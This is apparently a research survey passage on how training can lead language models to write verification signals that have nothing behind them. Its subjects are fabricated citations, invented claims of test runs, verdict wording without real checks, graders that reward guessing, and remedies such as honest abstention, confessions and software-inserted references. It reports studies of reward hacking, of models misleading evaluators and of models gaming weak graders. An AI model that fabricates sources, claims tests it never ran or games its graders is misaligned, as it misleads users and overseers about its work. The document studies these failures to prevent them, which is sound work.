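Two of the benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems, so gaps of two or three points mean little. The larger gaps show that the order of the steps matters much more than the checking words. Li and colleagues conclude that the content of individual steps has very little effect, but the result with all digits random contradicts a literal reading of this. Transcripts with wrong final answers may still contain mostly sound steps.

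The model trained on shuffled transcripts gave the clearest example of a phrase without a check. More than 92 percent of its answers began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. The method partly explains this, because Li and colleagues had divided the transcripts at points where the reasoning turned back or checked itself. Many shuffled transcripts would therefore have started with such a word, and the model reproduced that opening.

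Other studies found that flawed transcripts can be useful. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that training on model-written reasoning with wrong final answers can work better than training on correct human solutions. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model trained on 1,000 unfiltered transcripts scored 50.0 percent on a mathematics exam, compared with 43.3 percent for one trained only on the 421 with correct answers. That gap is two of the exam's 30 problems, and the unfiltered set was more than twice as large.

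*Beyond Semantics* (2025) trained models from scratch on reasoning unrelated to the problem it accompanied. These models solved problems about as well as models trained on correct reasoning. Later reinforcement learning raised accuracy but didn't make the written reasoning more valid. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a model's written checks are sound.

### Evidence of real internal checking

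Some written verdicts do depend on a comparison inside the model. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on CountDown, a game where the player combines a set of numbers to reach a target. Given the numbers 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, the model tries one combination after another and labels each "not 28" or "this works".

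Lee and colleagues looked for the parts of the model responsible for these labels. An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. Of the model's 576 heads, 33 attended strongly to the target number when the model reached a correct solution. They switched off three of these heads and tested the model on 300 problems whose solutions it had previously recognised. The model then rejected the correct solution to nearly every problem and kept searching.

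The verdict "this works" therefore depended on information from the target, unlike a fixed phrase. The training may have contributed to this, because the model's main reward was for correct final answers, and a false "this works" would have lost it that reward. But the model had similar components before reinforcement learning, so the training probably strengthened an existing check.

CountDown is an easy case because the prompt contains the target number, whereas a check of a historical date, for example, has no such number to compare with. Lee and colleagues also don't claim to have found the whole mechanism. In a larger general reasoning model, they had to switch off 351 heads to get a similar effect, and the model usually corrected its mistake afterwards.

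An internal comparison can also test the wrong thing. *The Validation Gap* (2025) studied four small models that can do simple arithmetic but often fail to detect errors in it. Some of their attention heads respond to whether the digits in a calculation's result match those in the final answer, so an error can go undetected if the same wrong number appears in both places. When the researchers modified a few of these heads, the models detected such errors much more often.

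### Auditing verdicts line by line

An evaluator can apply Patel's kind of audit to any model whose written reasoning contains both evidence and verdicts:

1. Have the model solve new problems in free generation.
2. Sample lines that contain evidence and a verdict. Include acceptances as well as rejections, and take only a few lines from each transcript.
3. Redo the arithmetic on each line and count the errors.
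4. Cover the verdict and work out what it should be from the numbers on the line, even if some are wrong. Then compare it with the verdict the model wrote.
5. Compare the two error rates.

Using the line's own numbers in step 4 keeps an arithmetic error from counting twice. If the arithmetic is often wrong but the verdicts follow from it, the model needs help with calculation, such as a calculator. If the arithmetic is nearly perfect but many verdicts are wrong, the model has probably learned the wording of the check without learning to make it, and the developer should look at the training transcripts.

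Suppose an evaluator samples 200 lines and finds 4 with arithmetic errors and 70 with wrong verdicts, or 2 and 35 percent. These invented results show how the verdicts relate to the evidence:

| Evidence on the line | Model wrote "keep" | Model wrote "drop" |
|---|---|---|
| A match (80 lines) | 14 | 66 |
| No match (120 lines) | 4 | 116 |

The model wrote "drop" on 97 percent of the lines without a match and on 83 percent of those with one. If it had followed the evidence, the figures would have been 100 and 0 percent, so the evidence made only a small difference. The table is necessary because the overall error rate can be low even when the evidence has little effect on the answer. If only 10 of the 200 lines had contained a match, a model that always wrote "drop" would have been wrong 5 percent of the time.

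An evaluator who can run the model can also change the evidence. Suppose the model needs a product ending in 4, tries 6 × 4 and keeps 6. The evaluator changes the required last digit to 5 throughout the problem and the preceding text, then has the model write the verdict again. No multiple of 4 ends in 5, so a model that checks should now write "drop".

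## Whether training makes unbacked signals more common

Patel's model learned to write verdicts without making the checks, but it learned this from artificial puzzles. It is harder to establish whether the ordinary training of an assistant makes fabricated references and invented test runs more common, because an increase could have several causes. Each leads to different expectations:

| Explanation | When unbacked signals should be most common |
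|---|---|
| Knowledge gap | On rare or obscure facts, at every stage of training |
| Imitation | After SFT on example answers that contain such signals |
| Reward | After training with a grader that favours the signal without checking it |
| Instruction-following | When the prompt asks for the signal and the model has learned to comply |
| Intent to deceive | When the model has information that the signal is false and the reader can't check |

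Training a model to follow instructions can also lead it to fabricate. If a user asks for two sources and the model has none, it may invent two to comply. This effect is hard to separate from the effect of reward, because developers also reward compliance.

### Fabricated citations at each stage of training

The most detailed evidence comes from *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, which Zain Naboulsi published in November 2026. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to measure. Naboulsi publicly registered the predictions and planned analysis before asking any model a question.

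The study used 900 questions about US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. In each field, 100 questions were about well-known works, 100 were about obscure but real ones, and 100 had no correct citation. It tested 12 checkpoints, or saved copies, of the two Tülu 3 models and the OLMo 2 model, each at four stages: base, SFT, preference training and final release.

Each checkpoint answered every question under four prompts, which gave 43,200 answers with 40,840 citations. Software looked up the citations in catalogues, and a language model with web search checked those it couldn't confirm. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated citation, so an answer without citations counted as not fabricated.

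On questions about obscure works, the estimated share of fabricated answers rose from 4.8 percent in the base models to 56.7 percent at the final stage. Compared with the base models, the odds of a fabricated answer were 10 times as high after SFT, 17 times as high after preference training, and still 17 times as high after the final stage. SFT therefore accounts for most of the rise, about four fifths when measured in log odds.

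The base models had few opportunities to fabricate, because they rarely cited anything:

| Stage | Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 70B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 21.3% | 18.7% | 5.3% |
| SFT | 61.5% | 66.6% | 54.9% |
| Preference training | 79.8% | 84.1% | 76.1% |
| Final release | 80.3% | 84.2% | 76.3% |

*Share of answers with at least one citation, across all questions and prompts*

On average, the share of answers with a citation rose from 15 to 80 percent. If the same fraction of those answers had contained a fake at every stage, this rise alone would have made answers with fabricated citations about five times as common. The low rate in base models is therefore weak evidence that they are less likely to fabricate a citation when they give one. Users still get far more answers with fabricated citations from the later models.

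The percentages are uncertain. In a hand check of 150 citations, 78 percent of those the system had labelled fabricated really were, and it had caught 78 percent of the fabricated ones. Naboulsi did the hand labelling alone. The model that judged the citations also became stricter partway through, labelling 37 percent of the early citations as fabricated and 49 percent of the next batch, although the mix of citations had hardly changed. A statistical test found no sign that this change affected some training stages more than others, so the comparison between stages is more reliable than any single rate.

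### What happens when a user asks for citations

One of the four prompts asked for at least two academic citations. This prompt raised the estimated share of fabricated answers from 34.2 to 73.7 percent among the post-trained checkpoints (all those after the base stage). Among the three original base models, it lowered the share from 9.0 to 0.8 percent, mainly because those models mostly stopped citing sources. These estimates adjust for differences between questions and between models. The raw shares moved in the same directions, from 39.5 to 68.9 percent for the post-trained checkpoints and from 15.8 to 2.5 percent for the base models.

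This comparison is stronger than the one between stages because the model stays the same and only the prompt changes. It still depends partly on how Naboulsi corrected the data. A hand check found that 8 of 20 citations confirmed by the catalogues were fabricated, so the judge re-examined 6,852 of the confirmed citations. Without the resulting corrections, the share in post-trained models still rises sharply, from 31.7 to 57.2 percent.

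A request for sources may lead to longer answers with more room for citations, but length explains only part of the effect. A control prompt asked for a thorough answer of similar length without mentioning sources. Post-trained models fabricated citations in an estimated 45.5 percent of their answers to this prompt, 28 percentage points less than when asked for citations. Without the corrections, the gap is 13 points.

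The number of citations explains another part of the increase, because an answer counts as fabricated if any of its citations is fake. If each citation independently has a 30 percent chance of being fake, an answer with two citations has a 51 percent chance of containing at least one fake. The share of fabricated answers can therefore rise even if each citation is as reliable as before.

Naboulsi later added three checkpoints, including a fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B. It responded to the request much as the post-trained models did:

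| Base model | Fabricated answers, neutral prompt | Fabricated answers, asked for citations |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 47.8% | 71.7% |

Naboulsi doesn't know why. The developers may have included example conversations in the base model's training text, which would make the distinction between base and post-trained models less clear. With all 15 checkpoints included, the estimated share in post-trained models still rose from 35.2 to 74.9 percent. But in a comparison of answers with the same number of citations, the difference between how post-trained and base models responded to the request shrank from a factor of 6.75 in the odds to 2.28.

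The fourth prompt told the models that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation. Under this prompt, 31.9 percent of answers included at least one citation, compared with 67.7 percent under the neutral one. We would expect models that follow instructions to cite more when asked to cite and less when encouraged to admit uncertainty.

### Whether the results point to reward

Naboulsi had predicted that training would raise fabrication most on questions about obscure works, reasoning that a model can't supply a correct citation from memory for either an obscure work or a nonexistent one. If a knowledge gap fully explained fabrication, the model should behave similarly on both kinds of question. But if training had taught it to fabricate where doing so is rewarded, fabrication should rise most for obscure works, where the incentive to give a plausible citation is strongest.

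Each stage of training multiplied the odds of a fabricated answer by about 2.4 on questions about well-known works. Contrary to the prediction, the increase was not measurably steeper on questions about obscure works, where the multiplier was 1.09 times as large (95 percent confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21). The 12 checkpoints gave only a 73 percent chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size. With 15 checkpoints, the chance was 83 percent and the ratio was 0.93, so the increase was slightly less steep for obscure works.

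This is evidence against the idea that training teaches models to fabricate selectively. It is weaker evidence against the idea that reward plays a role, because a grader that never opens the sources gives a fake citation the same credit on every kind of question. Rewarding citations this way could raise fabrication on all of them, which is the pattern seen here, and so could instruction-following.

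The timing is a better argument against preference training as the main cause, because most of the increase came with SFT, when no grader scores the model's own answers. Reward may still have contributed indirectly, since people or models may have chosen the SFT examples partly because they looked well sourced.

Naboulsi built a simple preference model to test whether a careless grader would favour the later models. Its four inputs were the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the authors and the venues looked. It had no information about whether the citations existed. Naboulsi trained it on Tülu answers, then used it to compare 3,600 pairs of OLMo answers, each with one from the base model and one from the final release. It scored the final release's answer higher in 86 percent of pairs.

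When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure fell to 52 percent. Naboulsi concludes that the preference model rewarded the number of citations, not how convincing they looked. The evidence that appearance didn't matter is thin. Of the 904 pairs with equal counts, 856 were ties, probably because neither answer cited anything. In the other 48, the preference model chose the final model's answer 38 times, so appearance may matter too.

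The preference model is also a weak stand-in for a real grader. Half of its training answers came from post-trained checkpoints, and it seems to have learned to recognise their style of citation. Its 86 percent result shows that the same style appears in another model family, but not that a grader used to train Tülu or OLMo rewarded it.

Naboulsi cites two studies that give more support to reward as an explanation, though neither was about citations. Wen and colleagues found that models trained with human feedback learned to mislead evaluators, although nobody had trained them to do so. Qi and colleagues trained a model on 80 tasks that it could pass by cheating, and it then misbehaved in very different situations.

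### Whether the model has information that a citation is fake

Intent to deceive would require the model to have information about whether its citations are real. Naboulsi looked for this information in Tülu 3 8B using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations while it processes text. A probe trained to separate true from false general statements also did well on new general statements. But when applied to the model's citations, it scored a random real citation above a random fabricated one only 43 percent of the time, no better than guessing.

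A probe trained directly on citations did much better. It ranked 89 percent of such pairs correctly on questions it had not seen, compared with 52 percent for a probe trained to estimate question difficulty. The activations therefore contain information correlated with fabrication beyond question difficulty, at least as Naboulsi measured it.

That doesn't mean the model uses the information or "knows" that a citation is fake. Much of the information may come from the text alone. Naser's classifier, which saw only the wording of a reference, ranked 83 percent of pairs correctly, though on different data and with looser labels. To test for intent, researchers would have to change the information inside the model and see whether it fabricates less, or see whether it fabricates more when it expects nobody to check. Naboulsi did neither and makes no claim about deception.

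### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine score answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but an honest "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer with invented details. Developers who want higher scores on such tests therefore have reason to make their models guess.

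They propose stating a confidence target t in each question and taking away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns one point and an abstention none. For a model with probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The average score for answering is above zero only when the model's confidence, p, is greater than the target, t. At a target of 75 percent, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points (the paper gives 2, which doesn't fit its own formula). A model that is 60 percent confident would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should abstain. A model that is 90 percent confident would gain 0.6 points on average.

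The incentive is even stronger when nobody opens the citation, because a made-up citation then earns as much credit as a real one.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) again attribute part of the problem to tests that measure only accuracy. Their argument is about incentives, and it doesn't establish how much of any particular model's fabrication comes from those incentives. They also cite work in which preference training made some errors less common, such as popular misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

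Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the effect of scoring directly. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with four possible answers and an option to abstain. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess was worth

0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75

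points on average. When abstaining also lost 3 points, the model guessed more as the questions became less familiar. When abstaining cost nothing, it abstained more. The same happened with open trivia questions. This is good evidence that a reward can determine whether a model guesses or admits that it doesn't know, although the model was small and none of the answers contained references.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

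The same researchers offer an explanation that doesn't depend on reward. Suppose an SFT example contains a fact the base model never learned. The model can't easily connect the question with the right answer, but it can still lower its training loss by learning what kind of answer goes with unfamiliar questions. It then gives that kind of answer to other unfamiliar questions.

Kang and colleagues tested this by training models on three different sets of trivia examples. The first set gave the correct answer to every question, and the model trained on it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second set answered every unfamiliar question with "I don't know", and as the test questions became less familiar, its model gave that response more often instead of a wrong answer. The third set had the same number of "I don't know" answers as the second, but spread at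 random over familiar and unfamiliar questions, and its model abstained about equally often on both.

Correct training answers can therefore teach a model to make things up if it can't produce those answers from what it learned earlier. Kalai and colleagues also cite Gekhman and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on new information can first lower the rate of made-up answers and later raise it.

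The same thing could happen with references. If SFT examples cite real papers that the base model never learned about, the model may learn to give a title, authors and a year whenever a question calls for a source. This would explain why most of the increase in Naboulsi's study came with SFT, and why it affected all kinds of question. But Kang and colleagues' examples were short trivia and multiple-choice answers, so applying their finding to references is conjecture.

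Graders can go wrong in the same way. A reward model whose unfamiliar training examples were all correct came to rate other unfamiliar answers as correct too. Such a model could give full credit to an obscure reference because the reference is unfamiliar.

### What newer models do

If training makes fabrication more common, newer models might fabricate more. *ResearchMath-14K* (Son, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared four pairs of older and newer open models on 90 research-level mathematics problems. The models had no internet access. A search agent then tried to find each reference that their solutions cited.

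| Older → newer model | References per solution | Fake references per solution | Share of references that were fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 → V4-Pro | 4.9 → 57.8 | 0.5 → 11.6 | 10.2% → 20.1% |
| Kimi K2 → K2.6 | 1.9 → 60.0 | 0.1 → 8.3 | 5.3% → 13.8% |
| Qwen3 30B → Qwen3.5 35B | 6.5 → 36.7 | 1.4 → 7.7 | 21.5% → 21.0% |
| Qwen3 235B → Qwen3.5 397B | 20.3 → 32.7 | 4.5 → 4.8 | 22.2% → 14.7% |

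Each of the four newer models produced more fake references per solution than its older counterpart, but also cited much more. The share of references that were fake rose in only two of the four pairs. Overall, the newer models' solutions contained about five times as many fake references, but the share of fakes was about 17 percent, compared with about 19 percent for the older models.

Son and colleagues suggest that recent models learned to cite while training with search tools and continued to cite when the tools were absent. If so, training that rewards backed references could still produce unbacked ones later. They present this as a hypothesis because the newer models also differ from older ones in size, data and other training.

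Other comparisons have shown the opposite. Naser cites Walters and Wilder's finding that 55 percent of GPT-3.5's references were fabricated, compared with 18 percent of GPT-4's. Better knowledge can lower the share of fabricated references even while training makes a model cite more often.

Training may also easily make a model more likely to claim it ran tests that it never ran. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, studied Qwen3.6-35B. The model did not claim to have run code when given their ordinary test prompts, but an earlier large search had found prompts that made it do so. They fine-tuned the model on examples of false claims to have run code, updating only 5 percent of the weights in a small added component. This produced the behaviour at 64 percent of the level reached by updating the whole component.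 The same limited training had no effect for two behaviours that the search had not found, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs.

The model therefore seems to have already tended to invent test runs, and a little training could bring this tendency out. In another experiment, researchers first trained a model to invent citations. It then learned to credit works to the wrong authors more readily than the model it was built from. Training on one kind of unbacked signal may make a related kind easier to learn. Neither experiment compared examples of invented checks with examples of real ones.

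### Marks that models inherit

Sometimes a model copies a mark of origin directly from its training data. The stock-photo company Getty Images sued Stability AI, whose image model Stable Diffusion had produced images with versions of Getty's watermark on them. The watermark indicates where a real stock photo comes from, but it has no such backing on a generated image. In November 2025, the High Court in London found that some of these outputs from early versions of the model infringed Getty's trade marks, although its findings were narrow.

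A statistical watermark marks text in a way readers can't see. The software that picks a model's next token slightly favours certain tokens according to a secret rule, and a detector later counts how often they occur. Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* that a model trained on watermarked text can learn to produce the watermark on its own. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues could detect training on watermarked text even when only 5 percent of a model's fine-tuning text carried the mark.

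These cases show that a model can pick up a mark from its training data without being rewarded for it, but they are a limited guide to other signals. A watermark is a pattern that recurs across many examples, so a model can learn it the way it learns a writing style. A keyed signature is different for every message, so a model can't learn to produce a valid one this way. A model can copy "All tests passed" as easily as a watermark, but whether the statement is true depends on what happened before it, and a model could learn that connection too.

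### The untested link

None of these researchers varied whether the signals in training examples were backed and then counted the unbacked signals the model produced. It is unknown whether unbacked examples do more harm than backed ones. Son and colleagues came closest in an early run, when they fine-tuned a small model on solutions they had not filtered for fabricated citations. The model produced degenerate text and scored near zero on most tests. They suspect the fabricated citations contributed, but the solutions had other faults too, and they ran this only once.

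An experiment could test the link with coding tasks. For each task, researchers would write four versions of the same transcript:

| | Transcript includes a test run | Transcript includes an unrelated tool call of the same length |
|---|---|---|
| **Ends with "All tests passed"** | Backed signal | Unbacked signal |
| **Ends with a neutral sentence of the same length** | Check without a signal | Neither |

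Every version would contain the same code and stated facts, all correct, so neither unfamiliar facts nor length could explain a difference. The unrelated call could, for example, list the files in a folder.

The backed transcript has to include the test run. If someone ran the tests but left the run out, the backed and unbacked transcripts would be identical, and a model couldn't learn different things from them.

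The researchers would then train a copy of one base model on each version and give all four copies new tasks without any tools, so any claim to have run the tests would be unbacked. The prompts shouldn't mention testing, because a model might then make the claim only to comply. A separate set of prompts could ask for tests, to measure how much the request increases these claims.

If transcripts ending in "All tests passed" led to equally many false claims whether or not the sentence was backed, the model would have learned the sentence regardless of its backing, and removing unbacked examples would not be enough to prevent such claims. If the unbacked transcripts led to more false claims than the backed ones, the model would have learned something about when to use the sentence. If neither kind led to more false claims than the transcripts with neutral endings, this kind of imitation would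 be an unlikely cause, at least for that model and amount of training.

Suppose the researchers want to distinguish a rate of 10 percent after backed examples from 15 percent after unbacked ones. They want an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference (80 percent power) and accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. With p₁ = 0.10, p₂ = 0.15 and their average p̄ = 0.125, the number of answers for each copy is

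n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

This gives 1.714/0.0025, or about 686 answers. If the researchers plan three such comparisons and split the 5 percent risk equally among them, they need about 915 answers for each copy.

These figures assume that every answer comes from a different task. If each task is answered m times and answers to the same task have a correlation of ρ, the number of answers needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With five answers per task and a correlation of 0.3, that factor is 2.2, so each copy would need about 1,510 answers from 302 tasks. Giving all the copies the same tasks can recover some of the lost precision.

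Two copies of a model trained on the same transcripts in different random orders may behave differently, and collecting more answers from each copy can't correct for an unusual training run. The researchers should therefore train each version several times and compare the differences between versions with the differences between runs of the same version.

To test the role of reward, researchers would need to train three copies of the same SFT model, each with a different grader. The first grader would give a point for every claim of a test run, the second would give the point only if the execution log contained the run, and the third would ignore such claims. If the model trained with the first grader made more false claims than the other two, the reward would be the cause. Instruction-following couldn't explain the difference, because all three models would have the same starting weights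 and prompts.

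## Preparing training data and software so that signals stay tied to checks

Nobody has run such experiments, so a developer who wants fewer unbacked signals has to rely on evidence about related problems, mainly false claims in general. The developer first makes choices about the training data, then about the rewards, and finally about the software around the finished model.

### Correcting the examples

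A developer can start by running the usual checks on the training transcripts, using a program that looks up each reference and compares each "all tests passed" with the log saved alongside the transcript. If a signal fails its check, the developer can delete the transcript or correct the sentence, for instance to "I ran 41 of the 212 tests, and all 41 passed". Filtering by final answer isn't enough, because a transcript with correct code can still contain an invented test run.

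*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Thulke and colleagues that removing training examples that were unfaithful to their source documents made a model's answers more faithful to the documents it received. Whether the same holds for references and test reports is an open question.

Deleting whole examples can also do harm. In *PRISM*, Xu, Zheng and Song (2026) tested a filter called NOVA, which keeps the examples most familiar to the base model. The average score on three factual tests rose from 73.0 to 74.9 for Qwen3-8B but fell from 71.5 to 67.2 for Llama 3.1 8B. NOVA doesn't select by failed checks, so the comparison is loose, but the result is a reason to correct a bad sentence where possible and keep the rest of the transcript.

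### Keeping claims within what the base model can recall

A true claim can still be a bad training target if the base model never learned it, as Kang and colleagues found with trivia. Becker and colleagues therefore rewrote a set of 3,468 training answers to contain only claims that their base model, Qwen3-4B, could recall:

1. A second model splits each answer into claims and writes five questions about each factual claim.
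2. The base model answers every question twice.
3. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one.
4. The second model removes the unknown claims and rewrites the answer, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

About 79 percent of the factual claims passed. Becker and colleagues then trained one model on the original answers and another on the rewritten ones, and asked both for biographies of 500 people.

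| | Original answers | Rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 4 | 252 |
| Supported claims | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Unsupported claims (calculated) | about 9,000 | about 2,000 |
| Share of claims with support | 36.0% | 56.2% |

The second model made far fewer false claims, but it refused half the requests and gave half as many supported claims. Each model gave about ten supported claims per biography it wrote. The number of unsupported claims per biography fell from 18 to 8, partly because the second model mostly declined to write about the people the first had got wrong. The study's summary score improved much more, from 34 to 76 percent, because it counts a refusal as fully supported.

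To test the cause more directly, Becker and colleagues varied the share of factual claims in the training answers that were known. The share of biography claims with support was 39 percent when none or half of the training claims were known, and 52 percent when all were. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a developer has to remove nearly all the unknown claims to gain much. The experiment covered one model and one dataset, and the answers with more known claims were also somewhat longer.

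The method takes a lot of computation, since every factual claim requires ten answers from the base model and a judgment on each. The average score on four general tests fell slightly, from 69.8 to 68.9. On a test of following instructions, the drop came entirely from refusals, mostly of creative-writing tasks.

None of these tests involved references. A developer could apply the same idea by removing a cited paper from a training answer if the base model can't recall its authors and year. The developer could instead place the paper's record in a search result earlier in the transcript, so that the model can learn to copy a reference from there.

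### Limiting what the model learns from risky claims

Xu and colleagues leave the text unchanged and alter the training loss instead. Their method, PRISM, marks the factual parts of each answer and gives each sentence a risk score from 0 to 1, which is higher if the sentence has weak support or depends on another risky sentence. It then minimises

loss = ordinary SFT loss + λ × average of [α × (−ln(1 − p))]

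Here p is the probability the model gives to the next token of the training text, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α is the sentence's risk score, which is zero outside factual passages. The ordinary loss pushes p towards 1, and the added term pushes it back down, most strongly when p is close to 1. The expression −ln(1 − p) is 0.9 at p = 0.6 and 4.6 at p = 0.99.

The penalty applies only if the token is already the model's first choice and would remain so after its probability was cut in proportion to the risk. Oddly, this means the riskiest sentences get no penalty, because at a risk of 1 the cut removes all the probability and no token can meet the condition.

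Compared with ordinary SFT, PRISM raised the average factual score from 74.0 to 74.5 for Qwen3-4B, from 73.0 to 75.7 for Qwen3-8B and from 71.5 to 72.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. The smallest gain could easily be chance, because scores seem to vary by much more than half a point between training runs. On one instruction-following test, Qwen3-4B scored 60.8 without the penalty, 53.4 with a penalty strength of λ = 0.01, 63.4 at λ = 0.1 and 51.8 at λ = 0.5. At λ = 0.5, the average over four general tests also fell below that of ordinary SFT, so too strong a penalty can reduce general performance.

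All three factual tests gave the model documents to use or judged its answer against a supplied text. They therefore provide little evidence about what the model invents from memory, which is the main concern with references.

### Putting the evidence next to the verdict

In the transcripts for his puzzle experiments, Patel required every line with a verdict to restate the evidence for it. A good line reads roughly "target ends in 4; 6 × 4 ends in 4; match, keep 6". A line that checks a reference could give the title, first author and year from the catalogue next to those in the request, followed by "match" or "no match".

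Patel reports no separate gain from this rule, and the cryptarithm transcripts that followed it failed like the rest. Its clearest benefit is for auditing, because before a transcript enters the training set, a program can recompute the verdict from the line. The evidence has to come from a real lookup, and the rule makes every transcript longer. When a model can already solve some problems, training it on its own successful transcripts is better supported.

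### Examples of honest abstention

Adding refusals to the training data doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to use them. In the experiment by Becker and colleagues on known claims, each of the three training sets contained 302 refusals among its 2,079 examples. The model trained on only known claims refused 214 of the 500 biographies, while the other two models refused 13 and 4. Training answers full of unfamiliar facts can apparently cancel the effect of the refusals.

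A model can also refuse more questions without getting much better at telling which ones are unanswerable. Becker and colleagues tested their main models on part of an existing benchmark, UnknownBench, in which half of the questions are answerable and the other half are unanswerable because invented terms replace ordinary nouns. Training on the rewritten data raised the refusal rate from 51 to 79 percent on the unanswerable questions and, as calculated from the published precision figures, from about 24 to 47 percent on the answerable ones. Overall accuracy rose by 2.6 points on this set and by 3.8 on another, and fell by 1.8 on a third.

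A related method, SEAL, gives the model a special token for rejecting a training target it can't support. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, SEAL raised one model's average factual score by two points, lowered another's by one and left the third's unchanged.

For verification signals, a developer can tie abstention to an event in the transcript. If a catalogue search returns nothing, the training example ends with "I couldn't find this paper". If the test command crashes, the example ends with a report of the crash. The same tasks should also appear with searches and tests that succeed, or the model may learn to abstain regardless of the result.

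### Rewarding signals only after they resolve

Training can increase fabrication, but its later stages don't always do so. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, Becker and colleagues found that the share of biography claims that were supported rose from 31 percent after supervised fine-tuning to 46 percent after preference training and 52 percent after reinforcement learning. Refusals rose over the same stages, from 9 to 200 and then 229. The effect of these later stages depends a lot on what the reward measures.

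*DR Tulu* (2025) trains research agents by reinforcement learning and rewards them for the share of their cited identifiers that match a passage they retrieved. An invented identifier lowers this share. A model judge also scores whether the cited passages support each claim, and a claim that needs a citation but has none scores zero.

How a developer combines the two scores matters. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives content quality a weight of 0.6 and structural quality 0.4. If structure means that the identifiers resolve, as in *DR Tulu*, an answer that attaches real but irrelevant passages to every claim earns

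0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

A model could learn to collect those points by adding citations at random. Multiplying the two scores would give such an answer no points. The judge's instructions in *DEEPRUBRIC* also call a statement "fully supported" if the passage supports most of it, so a model could add an unsupported detail and keep full credit.

*ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to find the missing citation for a passage. To exclude invented papers, it requires the final answer to be a paper that the model retrieved and the software found in the Semantic Scholar index. The reward depends on whether the model picks the paper the original author cited, even if that paper is a poor source or another is equally suitable.

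In *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), a judge checks how much of the agent's reasoning has cited support. The agent gets extra reward for that support only if its final answer is right, so good-looking citations can't raise the reward for a wrong answer. The drawback is that an agent that honestly reports it couldn't find the answer gets no extra reward either.

### Giving credit for reporting a failed check

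*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) points out that most agent benchmarks also give a made-up tool result the same score as a truthful report of failure when both answers are wrong.

Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a successful check and misses one in five false claims of success. An agent whose tool has failed earns 0.2 points on average by claiming success and nothing by admitting the failure. If the grader gives 0.3 points for an honest failure report, the agent scores higher on average by admitting the failure. A penalty for false claims that the grader catches would increase the difference.

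A report of failure is also a verification signal, and a model can write "the page wouldn't load" without trying to load it. The grader should give credit for reporting a failure only if the execution log contains the failed call. It should also check that the call was well formed, or an agent could earn the credit by sending a call that was bound to fail. The credit has to stay well below the reward for success, because otherwise the agent may stop looking for another way to do the task.

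### Training models to disclose shortcuts

An agent could also report its failures separately from its answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to do this. After the answer, a system message prompts the model to write a "confession", in which it lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, states whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting a shortcut.

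On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases on average. That is a share of all cases, so the share of violations it failed to confess is higher. For example, if the model had broken instructions in 40 percent of cases, it would have failed to confess 11 percent of its violations.

OpenAI also tested a weak grader by having a less capable model score both the answers and the confessions during training. The answers improved according to this grader but got worse according to a stronger one, so the model had learned to raise its score without improving its answers. The confessions nevertheless became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed in nearly all cases where it had failed to comply. OpenAI attributes this to an honest account being easier to produce than a consistent false one. That may stop being true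 for more capable models or longer training, and OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, with limited data and computation.

Almost all the missed confessions came from cases where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its mistake. Confessions are therefore less useful for catching fabricated references, because a model that fills a knowledge gap with a plausible title may not detect the error. Skipped tests are easier to detect because the transcript contains no test run, but a confession about them still has to be compared with the log.

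OpenAI detected the worsening answers because it had a stronger evaluator that it did not use in training. Developers who reward any of these signals need something similar, such as a second catalogue or a sample of answers that people check by hand.

### Letting software insert the reference

Software can prevent some errors whatever the model has learned. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (Szeider, 2026) describes a tool for DBLP, a database of more than six million computer science publications. The model searches the database and gives the software the key of the record it selects. The software then fetches the full entry and writes it to a file, so the model never types the authors, title or DOI.

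Szeider tested three designs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, using 104 vague descriptions of papers and repeating the test three times.

| Result | Web search, model types the entry | DBLP search, model types the entry | DBLP search, software writes the entry |
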